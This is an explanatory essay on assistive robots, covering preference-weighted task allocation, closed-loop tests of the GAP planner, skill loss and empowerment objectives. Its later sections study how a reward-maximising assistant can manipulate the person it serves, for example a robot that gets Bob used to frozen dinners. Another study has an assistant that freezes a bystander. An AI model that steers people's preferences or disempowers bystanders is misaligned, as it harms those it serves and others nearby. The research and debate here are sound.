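*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* reports a 2026 experiment in which 14 people at an Italian robotics institute worked with a robot arm to assemble two Tangram figures, 14 pieces in all. In one condition, participants made at least one spoken request, such as which part to start with, and placed whatever pieces they liked while the robot adapted to their choices. In the other, a screen assigned a piece to each partner, and participants had to follow the assignments.

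Twelve people preferred the first condition, one preferred the second and one liked both equally. When the robot fitted in with their preferences, participants found its choices clearer (p < 0.05) and more predictable (p < 0.01), and they were less frustrated (p < 0.01). They also finished sooner and spent less time idle (p < 0.001 for both). Mental demand was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.52).

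These are large advantages, but the experiment doesn't show how much of them came from following preferences. In the first condition, people also chose their own pieces and worked at their own pace, while in the second, the robot set the pace and the job ended after a fixed number of robot actions. A third condition, with free choice but no spoken requests, would have separated the effect of following preferences from the effect of these other differences. The shorter idle time could account for some of the better ratings, as the MIT results suggest.

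The cost function gives a person's request far more weight than efficiency. It multiplies several factors, and the robot does the available task with the lowest product. The preference factor is 0.01 for a task the person wants the robot to do, 100 for one they want to do themselves, and 1 otherwise. The distance factor is lower for pieces farther from the person's hand. If someone asks the robot to place the piece beside their hand, where the distance factor is 1, the product is 0.01. A piece ten times as far away that nobody has mentioned has a product of 0.1, so the robot still places the requested one. The other piece would have to be more than 100 times as far away for the robot to choose it instead.

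That is sensible for Tangram pieces, where an inefficient choice wastes a few seconds. With the same numbers, a factory robot would accept a long delay to follow a casual remark.

### When the preference matters more

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. A Lego session at MIT lasted about 90 minutes, and a bad schedule could cause mild boredom at worst. The researchers point out that their participants were mostly students and young professionals whose jobs were not threatened by robots. Their study also offered only two types of task, and someone who does the same job every day for years may develop stronger and more complicated preferences. MICoBot's participants, who preferred the robot that asked more of them, also helped with small jobs for a short time.

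Physical care is different, because the person can't easily step away from a robot that is handling their body. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), a review that covers physically assistive robots, cites evidence that adapting to the preferences of groups of similar users made assembly teams more efficient. It also cites studies in which people felt that fully autonomous assistance reduced their control. Canal and colleagues tested their shoe-fitting robot with simulated users, so those tests provide no evidence of how people respond to physical care that follows their preferences.

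A cost function for a robot that dresses people may need a separate term for loss of control. The Lego builders were willing to hand over the schedule, but they gave up only the choice of who fetched the bricks, so their willingness is a poor basis for setting that term to zero.

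## When people change their behaviour in response to help

After watching Bob make breakfast alone for a month, a robot could learn where he puts each object, when he moves it and how much effort each step takes him. But because no robot helped with those breakfasts, the observations can't show what Bob will do when he finds his cereal bowl already on the kitchen counter, half an hour before he planned to carry it from the cupboard to the table.

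Suppose the robot moves a bowl from the cupboard to the counter, and every move Bob makes costs him 1. If he eats at the counter, he builds on what the robot did and saves a move. If he carries the bowl on to the table, he redirects it and saves nothing. If he puts it back in the cupboard and fetches it later, he makes two moves instead of one. The same placement therefore has a helpfulness of 1, 0 or −1, depending on his response. He may also wait for the robot to finish, or search for the bowl, and a cost model fitted to Bob working alone doesn't include a cost for either.

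### Value as well as cost

Patel and Chernova propose a measure that includes these responses. Each goal that a person completes has a value, and each action has a cost. They compare what happens with the robot to what would have happened without it:

net benefit = ΔV − ΔC

Here ΔV is the change in the total value of completed goals, and ΔC is the change in the total cost of both agents' actions. A robot can lower the cost of something the person would have done anyway, achieve a goal they would have left undone, or free their time for another goal. A mistake raises ΔC if the person has to repair it.

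Freedman and colleagues define helpfulness with the person's goal held fixed, so their measure leaves out any benefit that comes from the person changing their goal. This matters in an example from Patel and Chernova, in which a busy person always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. When a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person has time to make a vegetable omelette instead of scrambled eggs.

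As an example with invented numbers, suppose the person has 15 minutes. Each minute they spend cooking adds 1 to the cost, and the robot's work adds nothing. The toast and hash browns take 10 minutes, scrambled eggs take 5 and an omelette takes 12.

| Breakfast | Value | Person's cost | Saving in cost | ΔV − ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled eggs, alone | 20 | 15 | – | – |
| Scrambled eggs, with the robot | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
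| Omelette, with the robot | 30 | 12 | 3 | 13 |

The saving in cost falls from 10 to 3 when the person switches to an omelette, even though they are better off. Treating the omelette breakfast as the fixed goal doesn't solve the problem, because the person couldn't have made it alone in 15 minutes, which makes both the cost of acting alone and the helpfulness infinite. The newer measure gives 13, and it can also distinguish between two assistive robots that complete the same otherwise impossible task at different costs. But it requires the designer to estimate what each goal is worth to the person, in the same units as effort.

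### Testing robots on users who respond

Researchers have often tested robots of this kind offline, by replaying a record of someone's day and checking whether the robot's actions match what the person did next. Patel and Chernova argue that this method misses two effects.

Mistakes can lead to more mistakes, because they create situations unlike those in the robot's training data. In one model, each error raises the chance of another by a fixed amount. If a robot starts by erring on 10% of steps and each error adds two percentage points, it errs at every step after 45 errors. The model's formula gives at least a 95% chance that this happens within about 800 steps. The model assumes that nobody repairs the damage, so it is probably too pessimistic about a home where Bob puts things back.

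Help can also change people's goals, as in the omelette example. A robot that plans for the recorded goals can do no better than one that anticipates which goals its help will lead to, and it does worse if the new goals call for different help.

To see how much this matters, Patel and Chernova ran a *closed-loop* test, in which the simulated user reacts to what the robot does and the robot then has to act in the resulting situation. They used routines from three simulated households, which were based on patterns people had supplied online. The robot could move objects, such as a bowl or a laptop, without being asked.

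The experiments used two kinds of simulated user. One was a language model, GPT-4o mini, which received the day's events so far and the user's plan for the next two hours, then chose whether to accept the robot's placement of an object, undo it or redirect the object. Its prompt included advice to put a raw steak back in the fridge but leave a remote control by the television if the user had no plans for it. The other user followed a script and didn't react to placements. It skipped any move the robot had already made and otherwise kept to its routine, fetching objects from wherever the robot had left them.

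The *F1 score* in the table is 1 for a robot that makes every useful move and no wrong ones. Net actions saved are the moves the robot spared the user minus the extra moves needed to undo its work. Perturbed actions are planned moves that the user had to change because an object was in the wrong place. Both are given as percentages of the moves the user would have made alone. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the language-model user and the second for the scripted one.

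| Method | F1 offline | F1 closed-loop | Net actions saved | Perturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216, 0.264 | 2.1%, 16.6% | 18.1%, 11.8% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002, 0.296 | −159.9%, 20.3% | 10.6%, 48.3% |
| Language model alone | – | 0.076, 0.310 | −174.5%, 19.5% | 62.1%, 25.2% |
| GAP | – | 0.388, 0.452 | 17.7%, 30.8% | 11.7%, 10.1% |
| Oracle | – | 0.617, 0.651 | 44.4%, 51.3% | 8.2%, 8.8% |

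SLaTe-PRO and STREAK are earlier methods that predict a person's next moves from their routine and carry them out. Both scored well offline but badly once the user could respond. With the language-model user, STREAK caused about 1.6 extra moves for every move in the original routine, even though the researchers had capped it at two actions per time step. Results were better with the scripted user, partly because it doesn't undo placements.

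The oracle knows the user's future moves and acts one time step ahead, but it saves the user only about half of them because people often make several moves within one step. GAP, the new method, therefore achieves 40% of the possible saving with the language-model user and 60% with the scripted one.

### How GAP learns what people accept

GAP stands for grounding, anticipation and planning. A language model first groups the user's moves into goals, such as making breakfast. GAP then learns the usual order of steps for each goal, infers which goal the user is pursuing, predicts the next one and looks for useful moves. It also learns from the user's responses in two ways:

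- **Acceptance.** For each object and destination, GAP estimates how often the user builds on a placement instead of undoing it. It starts with an optimistic estimate and gives older responses less weight. If the user has just rejected a placement, it avoids repeating it that day.
- **Timing.** GAP initially makes a move up to 30 minutes before the user would. A success extends this limit by about 1.7 minutes, and a rejection shortens it by about 3.3.

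A rejection changes the limit twice as much as a success, so the limit stays steady when the user rejects one placement in three. That rate may be acceptable for a cereal bowl, but it seems a high rate to aim for when the user finds corrections tiring.

Leaving rejected actions out of a robot's training data can make the robot less helpful. When Patel and Chernova did this, net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted user and perturbed actions rose by 19.1. They suggest that the cleaned data no longer resembled the home where the robot had to work.

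In another comparison, the robot watched without acting until the final five days. STREAK then saved only 0.4% of the scripted user's moves and perturbed 66.3%. GAP saved slightly more than before (36.1%) but also perturbed more (16.0%). So training on a person who acts alone doesn't always make a method save fewer moves, though it made both of these methods more disruptive.

### What the simulation leaves out

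Patel and Chernova assigned every action the same cost, plus an added cost for recovering from an unexpected placement. They didn't set a value for the added cost and reported perturbed actions separately, so it remains unclear whether GAP makes the user better off overall. If each perturbed action costs an extra x ordinary moves, GAP's net saving with the language-model user is 17.7 − 11.7x, which is positive only when x is below about 1.5. With the scripted user, the limit is about 3. For SLaTe-PRO with the language-model user, it is 0.12, so even a brief search for the bowl would cancel the saving.

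Both users were simulated, and the prompt told the language model to minimise its own effort. It could not get annoyed or enjoy laying the table. The users also couldn't adopt new goals, so ΔV was close to zero throughout and the test could not include a case like the omelette. The fall in scores is good evidence that offline tests can mislead, but real people might respond quite differently.

A smaller kind of adaptation does work with real people. In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), 32 participants did a painting task with four versions of a robot. Versions that adapted to how the person used the shared space got in the way less, and participants preferred them. Adapting the timing also reduced delays. The comparison covers seven rounds of one task, so it can't show how people change over months of help.

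### Reliance and loss of skill

Over time, people may stop doing what the robot does well. *SARI* (2022) describes a robot arm that shares control with a person using a joystick and learns the tasks they often repeat. Once the person is confident that the arm recognises a task, they may stop using the joystick and rely on the arm. That saves effort, but the robot then loses the input that would show that the person wants something different today.

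If people also lose skill, the robot's ordinary helpfulness perversely increases. Suppose cooking dinner costs Bob 10 alone and 4 with a robot, so the robot's helpfulness is 6. After a year he is out of practice, and cooking alone would cost him 15. The robot's helpfulness is now 11, although it does the same work as before. A comparison with a Bob who never had a robot still gives 6 on an ordinary day, and −5 on a day when the robot is broken and he has to cook alone. Patel and Chernova's formalism allows this comparison because its alternative history has no robot from the start, but a robot cannot observe that history.

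A planner could instead assign a value to practice. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, developed a driving assistant that does so. For each situation, it estimates how much better the driver would do with help than without. A large gap suggests that the driver has something to learn there, because they would do equally well either way if the situation were too easy or hopelessly hard. The assistant chooses a course with a high score on

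w₁ × average learning potential + w₂ × task performance

and steps back in the situations with most to teach. If it normally has 80% of the control and the learning potential is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, its share falls to 20%.

Sixty people tested the learning assistant in a driving simulator, half of them racing and half parking. They practised with this assistant, with a constant one that always had 80% of the control, or alone, and then drove unaided. In the racing task, people who practised with the learning assistant improved their lap times about five times as much as those who practised with the constant one. People who practised alone improved even more, but they had roughly twice as many collisions while practising and didn't learn to drive as smoothly. In the parking task, the learning assistant's advantage appeared mainly when people started from an unfamiliar angle.

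This is encouraging, but each group had only ten people and the experiment lasted about an hour. It also measured how much beginners learned, not how much skill experienced drivers keep over years of assistance. Srivastava and colleagues leave long-term retention to later studies.

Few researchers have studied people and machines adapting to each other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that both adapted in only seven, while neither adapted in 23. It also warns that repeated advice can erode the knowledge that distinguishes a person's contribution from the machine's.

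### Changing what the person finds costly

A robot can lower the value of a person's cost function by doing their work or by changing what bothers them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* how an ordinary objective can favour the second method. In their model, the state includes both the positions of objects and how the person currently judges outcomes, so the machine's actions can change both.

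Suppose a robot can cook Bob a fresh dinner, which costs him 3 in waiting and helping, or heat a frozen one. He dislikes frozen dinners, and each costs him 6. After ten of them he gets used to the taste, and from then on each costs him only 1. His cost for a fresh dinner stays at 3. The totals over 60 evenings depend on which Bob judges them:

| Who judges the dinners | All fresh | All frozen | Robot serves |
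|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is each evening | 180 | 110 | Frozen |
| Bob as he was at the start | 180 | 360 | Fresh |
| Bob as he is at the end | 180 | 60 | Frozen |

The robot in the first row minimises the cost Bob feels each evening, and it needs no intention to manipulate him. The fifty easy dinners outweigh the ten unpleasant ones that come first. If the robot planned for fewer than 25 evenings, it would cook fresh, because the later savings wouldn't make up for the early discomfort. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a person's long-run average reward is higher after a permanent change in their preferences than it could be without one, a machine that maximises reward as they feel it will bring about the change, given a long enough horizon.

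Short horizons can leave out delayed harm, so they aren't a complete solution. A website optimised only for the next click may show misleading headlines, even though these lose the reader's trust later.

Keeping Bob's original costs isn't enough either. If he already liked frozen dinners when the robot learned his tastes, the robot would keep serving them, and might steer him back to them if he began to want something better. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that follows his initial wishes would push him into that life and keep him in it.

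The numbers alone aren't enough to judge whether an influence is acceptable, just as a person's choices alone aren't enough to distinguish a bias from a preference. Exercises after an operation, unpleasant for ten days and easy afterwards, could have the same costs as the frozen dinners, but most people would want the robot to persist with the exercises. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that a system has to identify why someone's preferences changed before it can determine whether to follow them.

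Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals requires a plan to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that this requirement would often make inaction the recommended choice.

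The rule isn't always so cautious. Suppose that cooking alone costs Bob 5 an evening, whichever dinners he likes. All-fresh dinners then pass the test, because both versions of Bob prefer a cost of 180 to one of 300. But a plan with 40 frozen dinners and 20 fresh ones also passes, and it costs the original Bob exactly 300, the same as cooking alone. The rule would therefore let the robot change his tastes, as long as it helped him enough in the meantime.

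Kanwal and Tran think some influence is unavoidable and propose three limits on it. The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values, the person should endorse the outcome afterwards, and the system should not shift their preferences or beliefs too far. Later endorsement is a weak safeguard by itself, because Bob would endorse the frozen dinners once he was used to them. He would have to be protected by the limit on how far his tastes may shift, which a designer would have to set.

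Even asking about preferences can influence the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording a question moved people's stated preferences closer to the model a learning system assumed. One rewording also made the system's estimate of their goals more accurate, while another gave mixed results. A robot that asks Bob how much he minds frozen dinners should therefore keep its wording neutral and constant, or it may mistake the effect of new wording for a change in his preferences.

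### Keeping a person's options open

*AvE* (2020) proposes that, instead of estimating a person's preferences, a machine should increase their *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens next. In its simplest form, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the person could reach. If boxes block Bob's hallway and he can reach only 4 situations, his empowerment is 2 bits. Clearing the boxes so that he can reach 16 raises it to 4 bits, and the robot can do this without knowing where he wants to go.

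This approach is attractive when preferences can change. A robot that scores Bob's options gains nothing directly by persuading him to like frozen dinners, and it has a reason to keep fresh food in the house. But the score also doesn't account for what he finds unpleasant. A vehicle with this objective would have no reason to take over on residential streets just because its driver dislikes them. *AvE* concedes that its method can't outperform a helper that knows the person's goal.

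*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses *effective empowerment*, a version of empowerment that is easier to compute in complex environments and favours situations the person may want to reach. It measures how much information a person's actual actions carry about the state that follows, so the score depends on their behaviour as well as their freedom. If Bob does exactly the same thing every morning, his actions carry no information and his score is zero, however many other things he could have done. A robot could then raise the score by making him less predictable, so it still has some incentive to influence him.

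Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes around small grids. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then measured the bystander's effective empowerment over the next three steps. In 27–56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, one that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander less empowered than a randomly acting assistant did. For an assistant that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49–96%. The 96% came from a version that could freeze the bystander and often did so when the bystander moved near the user.

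An objective that added the user's and bystander's empowerment together increased the bystander's control in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The simulated people followed fixed rules and never responded to being blocked, whereas a real flatmate would probably complain or move the boxes back.
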